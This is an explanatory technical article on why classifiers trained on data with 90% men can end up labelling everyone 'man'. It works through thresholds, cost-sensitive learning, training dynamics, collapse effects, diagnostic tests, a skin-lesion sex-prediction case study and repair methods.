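They take the term from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied a model that identifies the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of the test pictures of cooking. For the verb "tuning", the share of men rose from 87.8% in training to 100% in the model's output, so a table for that activity alone would have an empty "woman" column. The base rate is close to that of the running example, and if the evidence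 were weak, the rule with the fewest errors would also label everyone as a man. But the paper did not measure how easily the model could tell men from women in those pictures, so weak evidence is only a plausible explanation.

Other researchers define bias amplification by comparing groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, uses the term when a model's predictions differ more between groups than the training data do. This definition can give the opposite result from Leino's. Suppose men make up 95% of one occupation and 85% of another. If a classifier labels everyone "man", the gap between the occupations falls from ten percentage points to zero. The classifier has then reduced bias by the group definition but amplified it as far as possible by Leino's.

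Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used a group-based measure in a controlled experiment. They created two artificial groups by inverting some images, and made one group more likely to belong to a given class. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the model could not easily recognise the class, it seems to have relied on what was usual for the group, much as the best rule relies on the base rate.

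### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts calling a woman "man" as exactly as bad as calling a man "woman". Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, drops this assumption and chooses the label with the lowest expected cost. Let C_W be the cost of labelling a woman "man" and C_M the cost of labelling a man "woman", with no cost for correct labels. Labelling a person "woman" has the lower expected cost when

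P(woman | x) > C_M / (C_M + C_W)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If mislabelling a woman costs nine times as much, it falls to 0.1, and the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 1. The nine-to-one costs cancel the nine-to-one prior odds. For the bell curves in the running example, the new threshold gives these results:

| D | Women labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Total errors | Total cost |
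|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 143 | 159 | 286 |
| 1 | 69 | 278 | 309 | 555 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 361 | 401 | 722 |

"Always man" and "always woman" both cost 900 in every row, so neither is the best choice at these costs, even with the weakest features. But at D = 0.5 the best rule makes four times as many errors as "always man", and six out of seven people it labels "woman" are men. A smaller difference in cost would hardly help. If mislabelling a woman cost three times as much as mislabelling a man, the threshold would be 0.25 and the rule would find fewer than three of the 100 women.

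*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a more extreme example, with one positive case in a million. A false alarm counts as a loss of 100 and a correct detection as a gain of 1,000,000. If all errors counted equally, predicting positive would require a likelihood ratio above about a million, but with these values it only requires one above 100.

Costs alone can also produce a constant rule. Elkan explains that if one label never costs more than another, whatever the true class, predicting the other is never necessary. If a company loses nothing by treating women as men but pays for every "woman" label, its cheapest policy is to label everyone "man", even if it knows everyone's gender.

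Penalising some errors more than others changes the classifier's objective. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that training this way does not in general produce the classifier with the fewest errors. That matters only to someone who wants the fewest errors, though it is sometimes presented as a weakness of the method. For anyone who cares more about failing to identify women, the extra errors are worth making. The threshold can also be moved after training, though adjustments have their own drawbacks, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns that discarding majority examples before training distorts the predicted probabilities unless someone corrects them afterwards.

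### When the population changes

Labelling everyone a man is 90% accurate only where 90% of people are men. Suppose a company trains a classifier on that population and then uses it on 500 men and 500 women. At D = 1, it would still label someone a woman only if the likelihood ratio in favour of "woman" was at least 9, and it would be right about 52% of the time. A rule suited to the new population would use a threshold of 1 and be right 69% of the time.

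Elkan's formula for converting a probability to a new base rate amounts to dividing the odds by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones. In a population where 10% are women, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A person there with a 20% probability of being a woman has odds of 1 to 4, and dividing these by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Where half the people are women, the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the probability 69%, so the person's label changes from "man" to "woman" on the same evidence.

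The conversion assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the women in the new population also differ from those in the training data, because they are older or were photographed with a different camera, the likelihood ratios may be wrong.

Some researchers deliberately use different proportions for training and testing. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions, varying the proportions of men and women in the training data. They tested all the models on a balanced set. When the training data were mostly male, the models did better on men, and two training methods meant to reduce the gap made little difference. These models predicted a diagnosis rather than sex, but the same design works for a gender classifier.

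### When the classifier need not choose

The labels discard information that the probabilities contain. At D = 0.5, someone with the average woman's score has about an 11% probability of being a woman, and someone with the average man's score has about 9%. Even a score two standard deviations above the women's average gives only 25%. A threshold of 0.5 labels all three people "man".

Someone who needs only a count of women can add up the probabilities instead of counting labels. If the probabilities are accurate for the population, they add up to about 100 over the 1,000 people, whereas counting labels would give zero because nobody would be labelled "woman".

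Another option is to let the classifier give no label when it is unsure. If withholding a label is a fifth as bad as an error, the best policy is to withhold it whenever the more likely gender has a probability below 80%. At D = 1, this leaves about 123 people without a label, 38 of them women. The other 877 are practically all labelled "man", and 62 of them are women. Fewer women receive the wrong label, but almost none receive the right one, because the inputs still contain too little evidence.

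### Is the classifier behaving correctly?

One could argue that a classifier that never predicts one gender is working as intended, because its developers wanted the fewest errors. Provost makes this point in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* about data in which 99% of cases belong to one class. If accuracy is the goal and the classifier will be used on similar data, he writes, labelling everything as the majority is "the intelligent thing to do". Leino and colleagues call the resulting bias unavoidable, in the sense that any attempt to reduce it also reduces accuracy.

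The usual reply is that accuracy was the wrong goal. Provost himself argues that with imbalanced data at least one of the two assumptions almost certainly fails, and that using a standard classifier without adjusting its threshold may be a critical mistake. Elkan notes that when one class is rare, a common method for building decision trees often cuts the tree back to a single node that puts every case in the majority class. He calls such a tree useless for decisions if missing a member of the rare class is a serious error.

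A classifier that labels everyone as the majority can be the correct solution to a badly chosen problem. If that rule is already the most accurate one possible, more training or a more powerful model will not change it. The developers have to change the penalties for different errors, allow other outputs or find better inputs.

The objection holds only if the constant rule is the best available. If the scores of the useful classifier in the running example follow the bell curves described above, its recall of 90% for both genders corresponds to a D of about 2.6. The most accurate threshold for that D would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 95%, and the classifier would recognise 66 of the 100 women. A constant rule would therefore be less accurate and less useful on the same inputs. Training can also fail to find the best rule. In one of Leino and colleagues' datasets, for example, removing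 weak features raised the accuracy of a nearly single-class model from roughly chance to 90%.

### Why imbalance does little harm when classes are far apart

A classifier trained only for accuracy on imbalanced data learns to always predict the majority only if the evidence is weak, a condition Zhao and colleagues leave out when they make this claim. With a 9 to 1 ratio, the best cut-off lies ln 9 / D standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, where D is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. That is 2.2 when D is 1 but only 0.55 when D is 4. *A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020) illustrates the same contrast with pairs of bell curves one and four standard deviations apart. The best cut-off between the distant pair hardly moves as the proportions change.

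In the distant pair, few people of either gender have scores near the cut-off, so moving it changes few labels. At D = 4, the most accurate rule finds 93 of the 100 women and mislabels about five men. If only 1% of the people were women, the most accurate rule would still find 80% of them at D = 4, but only about one in 50,000 at D = 1. In the running example, D must be at least about 2.1 for the most accurate rule to find half the women.

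Collecting more data of the same kind won't increase D. *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) varied overlap and imbalance separately in experiments with support vector machines, which look for a boundary between two classes. More training data was unlikely to improve accuracy when the classes overlapped heavily, but it could help when they were only imbalanced. Adding new kinds of input can increase D. Under Leino and colleagues' assumptions, D² is the sum of the squared separations of the individual inputs, so four independent inputs that each separate men and women by half a standard deviation give a D of 1, and sixteen give a D of 2. Real inputs often measure some of the same things, which usually makes the gain smaller.

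*A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) concludes that even very high imbalance does little harm if the classes are well separated and the training data contain enough examples of each. The second condition is necessary because the formulas above assume that both distributions are known, whereas a real classifier has to learn them from examples. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show in *When majority rules, minority loses* that ordinary training can learn the majority's traits first and take considerably longer to learn the minority's.

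## How training pushes a network towards one class

A neural network starts with random settings, and training improves them a little at a time. During training, the network can label everyone "man" for a long time, even when the inputs separate men and women perfectly. Most networks stop doing this if training continues, but some never do, and a developer who ends training too early is left with a one-gender classifier.

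### Why the majority sets the direction

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each person's actual gender. Gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each setting, and adjusts all the settings slightly to lower the loss. The gradient is a sum with one term per training example, and in the running example 900 of the 1,000 terms come from men.

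A model with two adjustable numbers, b and w, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its only input is a number x, which is +0.2 for every woman and −0.2 for every man, so a perfect classifier exists. The model computes the score b + wx and turns it into a probability of "woman" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Both b and w start at 0, so the model initially gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman.

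- For b, each man contributes 0.5 towards "man" and each woman 0.5 towards "woman". That is 450 against 50, a net 400 towards "man".
- For w, men and women contribute in the same direction, but the clue is small, so the total is only 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100.

After one step of size η, b is −400η and w is 100η. Women score −400η + 0.2 × 100η = −380η, and men score −420η. Both scores are negative, so the model labels everyone "man". Women still score higher than men, so its AUC is 1.0.

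The next table continues the calculation, using the average loss and a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Probability of "woman", for a man | Probability of "woman", for a woman | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 16% | 0.29 | 90% |
| Just before 2,500 | 6% | just under 50% | 0.12 | 90% |
| Just after 2,500 | 6% | just over 50% | 0.12 | 100% |

Predictions for the women recover because the men's contributions to the gradient shrink. A man given a 6% probability of being a woman contributes only 0.06 to the gradient for the bias b, while a woman at 50% still contributes 0.5 in the opposite direction. Once the two groups' contributions roughly cancel, most of the remaining change comes from the weight w, which separates men from women.

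The size of the clue matters a great deal. If it were +1 and −1 instead, the first step would raise the women's scores by 100η and lower the men's by 900η, so the model would label everyone correctly after that one step.

### When both classes improve

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, give the condition under which a small step lowers the loss for a particular class:

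1 + C × cos(α) > 0

C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of this class's own gradient, and α is the angle between the two. If the gradients have equal lengths, the condition fails only when they point in opposite directions. For the women in the running example, C starts at about 9, so cos(α) must be above −1/9, which means α must be below about 96 degrees. For the men, C is about 1/9, so the condition always holds.

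In the two-setting model with the small clue, cos(α) is −0.92 at the start. For women, the expression is 1 − 9 × 0.92 = −7.3, so the loss on women rises while the total loss falls. With the larger clue, the two gradients are at right angles, so cos(α) is 0 and both losses fall.

In the same paper, Francazi and colleagues trained a small image network on 30,000 pictures of animals and 500 of vehicles, a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall rose to 100% for animals and dropped to 0% for vehicles. They call this the minority initial drop. After about 200 epochs, the network had not begun to learn the vehicles. The average of the two recalls reached 70% on new pictures after about 2,200 steps.

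When the researchers rescaled the two classes' gradients to the same length, the network took about 122 steps, which is good evidence that the unequal lengths caused the delay. They expected the delay to grow in proportion to the imbalance, and their results roughly match this. For two pairs of classes with a 7 to 1 imbalance, the network needed 272 and 280 steps, about an eighth as many as at 60 to 1.

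Most networks train on small random batches instead of the whole dataset. In the running example, a batch of 32 people contains about three women on average, and about one batch in 30 contains none. A gradient based on three women depends heavily on which three they are, so its direction is much less reliable than that of the men's gradient. Francazi and colleagues found that with small batches, rescaling the gradients no longer prevented the drop, but putting equal numbers of each class in every batch did.

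The two classes' gradients can also differ in length if one class is harder to learn, so a network could favour one gender for a while even when trained on 500 men and 500 women.

### The best constant answer

After 200 steps, the two-setting model gives everyone a probability of "woman" fairly close to 10%, the base rate. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks generally behave this way early in training. The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest loss if the network ignores its input. In the running example, it is a 10% probability of "woman" for everyone, so a threshold of 0.5 labels everyone "man".

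The proof covers linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants like b). The layers of a linear network only multiply and add. Such a network learns several patterns linking inputs to outputs, starting with the strongest. Under the proof's conditions, the strongest pattern gives every input the same answer, even if the bias terms start at zero.

The proof's main condition is that every example has the same total similarity to the rest of the data, both in its inputs and in its labels. Ordinary gender labels don't meet this condition when the classes are unequal, because each man shares a label with 900 people and each woman with 100. To get a solvable case with a 2 to 1 ratio, Rubruck and colleagues had to give the rarer class two identifying labels instead of one, which they admit looks artificial. The proof therefore doesn't cover the running example, and the evidence for networks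 like those used on real images comes from experiments.

Experiments support the idea that a network's outputs move towards the best constant answer early in training. Researchers saw this with two different losses when they trained image networks on two handwritten digits, one twice as common as the other, and on a dataset of faces with 40 attributes. In another experiment, they removed the bias terms. The network still moved towards the constant answer on ordinary digits, which share many features, but not when the researchers placed each digit class in its own part of a larger image. Faces also have much in common, so removing the bias terms from a gender classifier probably wouldn't prevent this early stage.

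A balanced dataset can produce the same early stage. But its best constant answer is 50%, which doesn't favour either label.

### Thirty imbalanced datasets

In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked recall for both classes during training on 30 two-class datasets from public collections. They trained networks with two to six hidden layers for at least 250 epochs each. Recall for the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs on every dataset. Recall for the minority class typically fell to 0% early on and rose later. On three balanced datasets made from iris flower measurements, the networks learned both classes at about the same rate.

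A few datasets did not show the drop. One, on network intrusions, had 110 majority examples for each minority example, but its classes were very well separated and the network learned both equally fast. The larger clue has the same effect in the two-setting model. Another dataset, on proteins, had a similar ratio and less separation, but it contained about 1,290 minority examples. The network learned these more slowly than the majority examples, but without the early drop.

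The number of minority examples may matter because it affects how many batches contain any. Mustapha and colleagues made each batch between 1/100 and 1/32 of the dataset, so a typical batch of protein data contained at least ten minority examples. A dataset on bacteria had only seven, so most of its batches can't have contained any. The network went through the early drop on the bacteria dataset, but not on a mammography dataset with similar separation and a slightly higher ratio.

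The early drop was slight on the least imbalanced datasets, those with ratios below about 13 to 1. The running example has a ratio of 9 to 1, so a gender classifier trained on it might pass through the stage quickly. It might not, though, because Francazi and colleagues still found a clear delay in image experiments with a ratio of 7 to 1.

### Why catching up takes so long

Bachoc and colleagues compare the solutions a network reaches by training on everyone with the "stereotypical" solutions it would reach by training on the majority alone. They prove that when the minority contributes little to the loss, each solution of one kind is close to a solution of the other. For almost all settings of the network, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. The two goals conflict only near a stereotypical solution, where the gradients are tiny and progress is therefore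 slow.

The researchers measured the gap on an image task in which the minority was about 3% of the data. They first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. The network's parameters then changed by only 0.6% of their overall size, but the change took 469 epochs on average.

Their measure of the delay is the extra training needed for the minority's accuracy to reach a target, relative to the time the overall accuracy took. For a target of 90%:

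| Data | Minority | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | bluish images, 3% | 45% |
| Ten kinds of image, one cut to 1% of its size | 50 of 45,050 images | 145% to 450% |
| US census incomes | high-income women, 3% | 416% |

In the second row, the smaller networks generally needed the most extra training. The delay disappeared when the rare class kept 80% of its images. The census model predicted income rather than gender, so its result concerns a small group within the data, not a rare label. But the mechanism is the same, because the loss adds up over examples however a researcher groups them. The pattern also appeared with XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence and needed extra trees instead of extra epochs to catch up.

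These figures come from the training data. A network can correctly classify 90% of the women it trained on by memorising them, and still fail on other women.

### Why recall on new data can stay low

The networks in Mustapha and colleagues' study eventually reached nearly 100% recall for both classes on their training data. On new data, recall was generally lower for the minority class than for the majority, and the gap tended to grow with the imbalance. Training for more epochs had made the networks predict the minority class on the training data, where at first they never did, but it had done little to help them recognise new examples of that class.

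*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) explains why, using linear classifiers with many features relative to the number of training examples. With enough features, a classifier can exploit accidental details of any training set to put every example on the correct side of the cut-off, at least a distance κ (the margin) away from it. Those details don't help with new people, whose scores follow an ordinary bell curve. In training, the part of the curve that would have fallen short of the margin is piled up exactly at the margin.

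Both classes share what the paper calls an "overfitting budget". Moving the cut-off towards the women's scores means that the classifier has to push more of their training scores up to the margin, but there are only 100 of them. Moving it towards the men's scores would mean pushing many more scores. The solution that uses the least of this budget therefore places the cut-off close to the women's average.

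In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, the classifier pushed more than half of the minority's training scores up to the margin. Suppose the same happened to women, with the margin 0.5 standard deviations above the cut-off and their average score on new data only 0.3 standard deviations above it. Recall for women would be 100% in training but 62% on new data. If men's average score on new data were 2 standard deviations below the cut-off, their recall would be 98%. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern of scores when they trained a linear classifier on gene measurements, images and film reviews.

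This kind of overfitting lowers recall for women, but the classifier may still predict "female" for some inputs. In practice, it would stop doing so only if the average score for women fell well below the cut-off.

### Networks that favour a class before training

A network can also give everyone the same label before it is trained. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2024) describes an experiment in which untrained networks sorted pictures of dogs and cats. With one common design, most random starting points put nearly all the pictures in a single class, while another design usually gave a split close to even.

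Of the two designs, the biased one used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area of the image. The other used a function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically, and averaged each area. An untrained network has one output for each class and predicts the class with the larger output. In the biased design, the outputs' averages over all the pictures differ by a random amount, which can be larger than the variation from picture to picture. When it is, the same output is larger for almost every picture, so the network predicts one class almost every time. How developers scale the input data can strengthen the effect, and adding layers amplifies it where it already exists.

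The favoured class depends on the random starting point, not on the data. In the running example, an untrained network could label everyone "woman" and have an accuracy of 10%. If a developer trains several networks from different starting points and some label everyone "man" while others label everyone "woman", the initial bias is a likely explanation, because class imbalance pushes all of them towards "man".

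The bias also appears when developers add a new, randomly initialised final layer to a network trained for another purpose, which is a common way to build a gender classifier. If a programming error keeps that layer from training, the bias stays. Otherwise training gradually removes it, although more slowly when it is strong. Francazi and colleagues point out that the bias might help when the training data is imbalanced, though presumably only if it favours the right class.

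### Minority collapse and complete collapse

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "minority collapse" for an effect that occurs in tasks with several rare classes. A network's final layer has a set of weights for each class. When the ratio of common to rare examples passes a certain limit, the weights of all the rare classes become identical, and the network gives those classes equal probabilities whatever the input. The term does not refer to a classifier that never predicts "woman".

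A task with two genders has only one rare class, which has no other rare class to merge with. The term could apply to a classifier with the labels "man", "woman", "non-binary" and "unclear" if the last two were rare, because the network might then be unable to tell them apart.

Fang and colleagues predicted the collapse from a simplified model and then found it in image networks trained for 350 epochs on ten classes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents longer training from removing the collapse. Keeping the rare classes apart would require larger weights, and with so few rare examples, the penalty would increase by more than the loss would improve.

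A stronger penalty can make even the common classes collapse. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derive an exact limit in a similar simplified model. For equally large majority classes, everything collapses when

N² / n_A ≥ (K − 1) / (K × λ_W × λ_H)

N is the number of training examples, n_A the number in each majority class, and K the number of classes. λ_W is the strength of the penalty on the final layer's weights, and λ_H is the strength of the penalty on that layer's inputs, called features. Beyond the limit, these weights and features are all zero in the best solution.

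With 900 men and 100 women, complete collapse requires λ_W × λ_H to be at least 0.00045, but the women's features alone collapse at 0.00005. Dang and colleagues used a product of about 0.000000001 in several experiments, so ordinary settings are far below both limits for a dataset this small. The limits fall as the dataset grows, because the model sums the feature penalty over all examples but averages the loss.

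The model has no bias terms, so if it collapses completely, it gives everyone a 50% probability for each gender. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, and could be "woman". If the network had an unpenalized bias term, the predicted probability would settle at the base rate and everyone would get the label "man".

### Simpler methods that fall back on the majority

Methods that don't use neural networks can give everyone the majority label too, often because of one setting.

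**Nearest neighbours** finds the k training examples most similar to a new person and predicts their most common label. The running example has only 100 women among its 1,000 people, so if k is above 200, women are always less than half of the neighbours. The method then predicts "man" for everyone, however informative the inputs are. Smaller values of k have a weaker effect. For someone whose neighbours each have a 30% chance of being women, the method predicts "woman" 30% of the time when k is 1, 16% when k is 5 and less than 2% when k is 25.

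**Pruned decision trees.** A decision tree splits people into groups and gives each group its most common label. Splitting the running example by the necklace clue described earlier removes no errors, because men outnumber women in both groups. A tree that splits only when this reduces errors would therefore not make the split. But suppose a second clue applies to 60% of women and 20% of men, independently of necklaces. Among the 40 women and 90 men with necklaces, it applies to 24 women and 18 men. Labelling this group "woman" reduces the total errors from 100 to 94. If a developer prunes heavily, or requires at least 50 people in each group, the tree loses this group and labels everyone "man".

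Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights like weight decay, can make a logistic regression predict only one class. The two-setting model with the small clue is an ordinary logistic regression, and its w must reach about 7.1 before any woman's probability reaches 50%. If a penalty of λw²/2 is added to the average loss, any λ above about 0.003 keeps w below that value. The model then labels everyone "man", even though the clue separates men and women perfectly. In scikit-learn, where a lower value of the setting C means a stronger penalty, this happens when C is below about 0.35. The default is 1. If the clue were rescaled from ±0.2 to ±1, the penalty could be 25 times as strong before this happened.

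### Which collapses pass with more training

| Cause | Label everyone gets | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| The majority dominates the gradient | the majority's | the stage usually passes, though recall on new data may stay low |
| Initial guessing bias | either | passes, but more slowly if the bias is strong |
| Penalty too strong | usually the majority's | none |
| Too many neighbours, or too much pruning | the majority's | none until the developer changes the setting |
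| Inputs too weak | the majority's | none, apart from a few labels due to memorising |

Early stopping can make a temporary collapse permanent. Developers often end training when a measure on held-out data stops improving, to save time and limit memorising. In the two-setting model, accuracy is exactly 90% from the first step until about step 2,500. A rule that stops after ten checks without better accuracy would almost certainly end training during that period and leave a classifier that labels everyone "man". The loss falls throughout, from 0.69 to 0.12, so a rule based on the loss would let training continue.

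Stopping at a target accuracy carries the same risk if a constant classifier can reach the target, which in the running example means any target up to 90%. In the census data of Bachoc and colleagues, a model could reach the 90% target while misclassifying every high-income woman. On their image task with a 3% minority, they stopped training at an overall accuracy of 99%, which requires recognising at least two thirds of the minority. This took about 100 epochs. Accuracy on the minority itself took 140 epochs to pass 99%, and about 600 from an unfavourable starting point.

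Short trial runs have a similar problem. Developers often train many versions of a network briefly and keep the most accurate. If every trial ends during the early stage, all the versions score 90%, and developers can't tell which would eventually have recognised the most women.

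## Telling missing information from a misplaced threshold

An empty "woman" column has three possible explanations. The classifier's scores may carry no information about gender, or they may carry some but never cross the threshold. An error may also have occurred in preparing the data, training the classifier or turning its outputs into labels. All three produce the same contingency table, so a developer has to examine the scores and the steps that led to the labels.

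| Test | No information | Misplaced threshold | Broken pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by actual gender | same distribution for men and women | women score higher, but below the threshold | often one score for everyone, or women score lower |
| AUC | interval includes 0.5 | interval lies above 0.5 | often exactly 0.5, or well below it |
| Lowering the threshold | "woman" labels rise equally among women and men | they rise faster among women | everyone's label changes at once, or they rise faster among men |
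| Training on equal numbers | the two recalls add up to about 100% | both recalls usually exceed 50% | usually still one label |
| Label counts at each stage | both genders present until the predictions | both genders present until the predictions | one gender disappears earlier, or when software reads the answers |

### Examining the scores

AUC is the quickest summary of whether women tend to score higher, but it needs an interval. If the scores carry no information and there are no ties, the standard error of the AUC is √((W + M + 1) / (12 × W × M)), where W and M are the numbers of women and men tested. In the running example, the standard error is 0.030, so such scores would give an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56 in about 95% of tests. With only ten women and 900 men, the range would be 0.32 to 0.68. An AUC of 0.64 is strong evidence that the scores carry information in the first test, but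 almost no evidence of that in the second.

An AUC interval that includes 0.5 doesn't prove that information is missing. If it runs from 0.45 to 0.67, for example, the class separation D could still be about 0.6. The AUC can also be exactly 0.5 even when the scores identify everyone's gender. This happens if half the women score 0.05, the other half score 0.30, and every man scores 0.15. Plotting men's and women's scores separately would reveal the pattern.

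A threshold sweep recalculates the labels at many thresholds. These are the expected results for the running example at D = 1, if the scores are accurate probabilities:

| Threshold | Women labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Precision, "woman" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 59% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 29 | 41% | 109 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 85 | 31% | 148 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 278 | 20% | 309 |
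| 0.05 | 89 | 538 | 14% | 548 |

A threshold of 0.1 treats the two genders as if they were equally common. At that threshold, the classifier finds 69 of the 100 women and mislabels 278 of the 900 men. If the scores were useless, finding that many women would mean mislabelling about 621 men.

### Faults in the pipeline

Counting the labels at every stage catches many faults. If a developer uses 80% of the running example for training and keeps the same proportions of men and women, the training set should contain 720 men and 80 women. But if the file lists all the men first and the developer takes the first 800 rows, the training set contains no women. The classifier then has no examples of women to learn from, and changing the threshold won't reliably fix that.

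Swapped label codes produce a different pattern. Suppose the data use 1 for women, but the program that prints the results reads 1 as "man". At D = 1, the most accurate classifier labels about 992 of the 1,000 people "man", but the program would report them as "woman", and accuracy would be about 10%. If the program also reversed the scores, the AUC would be 0.24 instead of 0.76. An AUC that far below 0.5 shows that the scores carry information but are reversed.

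Language models sometimes give no answer, which adds another source of error. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking gave no inference about gender in six cases, or 40%. If a program turned missing answers into "man" and the model gave no answer for 40% of women, recall for women could not exceed 60%, even if all the model's answers were correct. If the program also recognised only "F" and "M" while the model wrote "female" and "male", it would label everyone a man. Counting missing and unreadable answers in a separate column of the table prevents both problems.

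A developer can also test the whole pipeline by adding each person's actual gender to the inputs. A working pipeline should then label almost everyone correctly. If it still labels everyone "man", the fault is in the code or the training settings, not in the original inputs.

### A sex-prediction model trained on skewed data

One of the skin-lesion models trained by Raumanns and colleagues is an unusually clear test case. It had two outputs, called heads, one predicting whether a lesion was malignant and the other predicting the patient's sex. As with their other models, they varied the sex ratio of the training data, kept the training sets similar in size and used a balanced test set. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and the same age balance for both sexes, so the sex-prediction head could not simply rely on diagnosis or age. They also kept only one image per patient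 to keep any patient from appearing in both the training and test data.

The paper reports the AUC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probability, so lower is better. A woman given a 0.1 probability of being female contributes a squared error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the women's score. The last column of the table was calculated from the Brier scores and does not appear in the paper.

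| Women in training data | AUC | Brier score, women | Brier score, men | Highest possible recall for the rarer sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.644 | 0.959 | 0.001 | 5.5% (women) |
| 25% | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.028 | 36% (women) |
| 50% | 0.732 | 0.234 | 0.238 | (equal numbers) |
| 75% | 0.691 | 0.040 | 0.645 | 47% (men) |
| 95% | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 6.9% (men) |

To see where the 5.5% comes from, let q be the share of women labelled "female" at a threshold of 0.5. Each of them has a predicted probability of at least 0.5, so her squared error is at most 0.25. For every other woman it is at most 1. The average therefore can't exceed 0.25q + (1 − q), which gives:

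0.959 ≤ 1 − 0.75q, so q ≤ 0.041 / 0.75 = 0.055

The test set had 1,264 images, half of them of women, so the head labelled at most about 35 of the 632 women correctly, and possibly none. By similar reasoning, it labelled at most about 0.4% of the men "female", because each of those errors adds at least 0.25 to the men's total. The "female" column was therefore empty or nearly empty.

Yet the head's scores contained some information about sex. With 632 people of each sex, the AUC of an uninformative classifier has a standard error of 0.016, so 0.644 is nearly nine standard errors above 0.5. If the scores followed bell curves, this AUC would correspond to a D of about 0.52, and a threshold halfway between the two averages would correctly label about 60% of each sex. The threshold therefore caused most of the failure to label women correctly.

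The head also learned less from the skewed data. Balanced training raised the AUC to 0.732, at which the head could recognise about 67% of each sex under the same assumption. The training set with 5% women had only about 176 images of women out of about 3,500. The AUC suggests that the head trained on this set learned a weaker way to tell the sexes apart, and that the threshold hid most of what it had learned. This is a milder conclusion than that of Raumanns and colleagues, who say the head could not learn a robust way to do so from skewed data.

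The head was also overconfident. If it had ignored the images and given everyone a 5% probability of being female, the women's Brier score would have been 0.95² = 0.9025, better than the actual 0.959. Probabilities calibrated for a population with 5% women could not have given women an average score worse than 0.9025. The heads trained on the other three skewed sets had the same problem with the rarer sex.

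This overconfidence limits what a base-rate correction can do. Changing the assumed share of women from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of "female" by 19, so the classifier would label anyone whose original probability of being female was above 5% as "female". By the same kind of calculation as before, at most 42% of the women had a probability that high. To reach the estimated 60%, a developer would have to choose the threshold from data instead of using the correction.

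The paper rates a Brier score near 0 as "strong" and one above 0.35 as "very weak", but in one sentence it swaps the terms, calling the majority's score weak and the minority's strong. The table clearly shows which sex the head predicted well. The paper also describes the head trained on balanced data as well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. The head's Brier scores of 0.234 and 0.238 are weak evidence for that, since giving everyone a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

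### Repairs and their costs

Moving the threshold is usually the easiest fix when the scores carry information about gender. It requires no retraining and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the classifier then mislabels more men, as the threshold sweep shows.

The developer also has to choose the threshold on a validation set, separate from the training and final test data. A threshold chosen on the test data will partly fit chance features of that data, so the reported result will overstate the classifier's performance. In the running example, a validation set of 200 people would include only about 20 women, so the best threshold could vary considerably from one sample to another.

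Reweighting multiplies the loss for each member of the rarer class. If every woman counts nine times, the men and women in the running example have equal total weight. A model that learns the reweighted probabilities well will then produce the same labels at a threshold of 0.5 as the original model does at 0.1. But its probabilities that a person is a woman will be too high for the real population. At D = 1, they would add up to about 418 women instead of 100. Dividing the odds by nine restores the original probabilities if the model has learned the reweighted ones accurately.

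Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats women's records, and exact duplication has the same effect on the total loss as reweighting. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial records, each at a random point between a real woman's record and one of its nearest neighbours among the women's records. Undersampling discards men's records. Cutting the running example to 100 men and 100 women removes 800 men, along with whatever the classifier could have learned from them.

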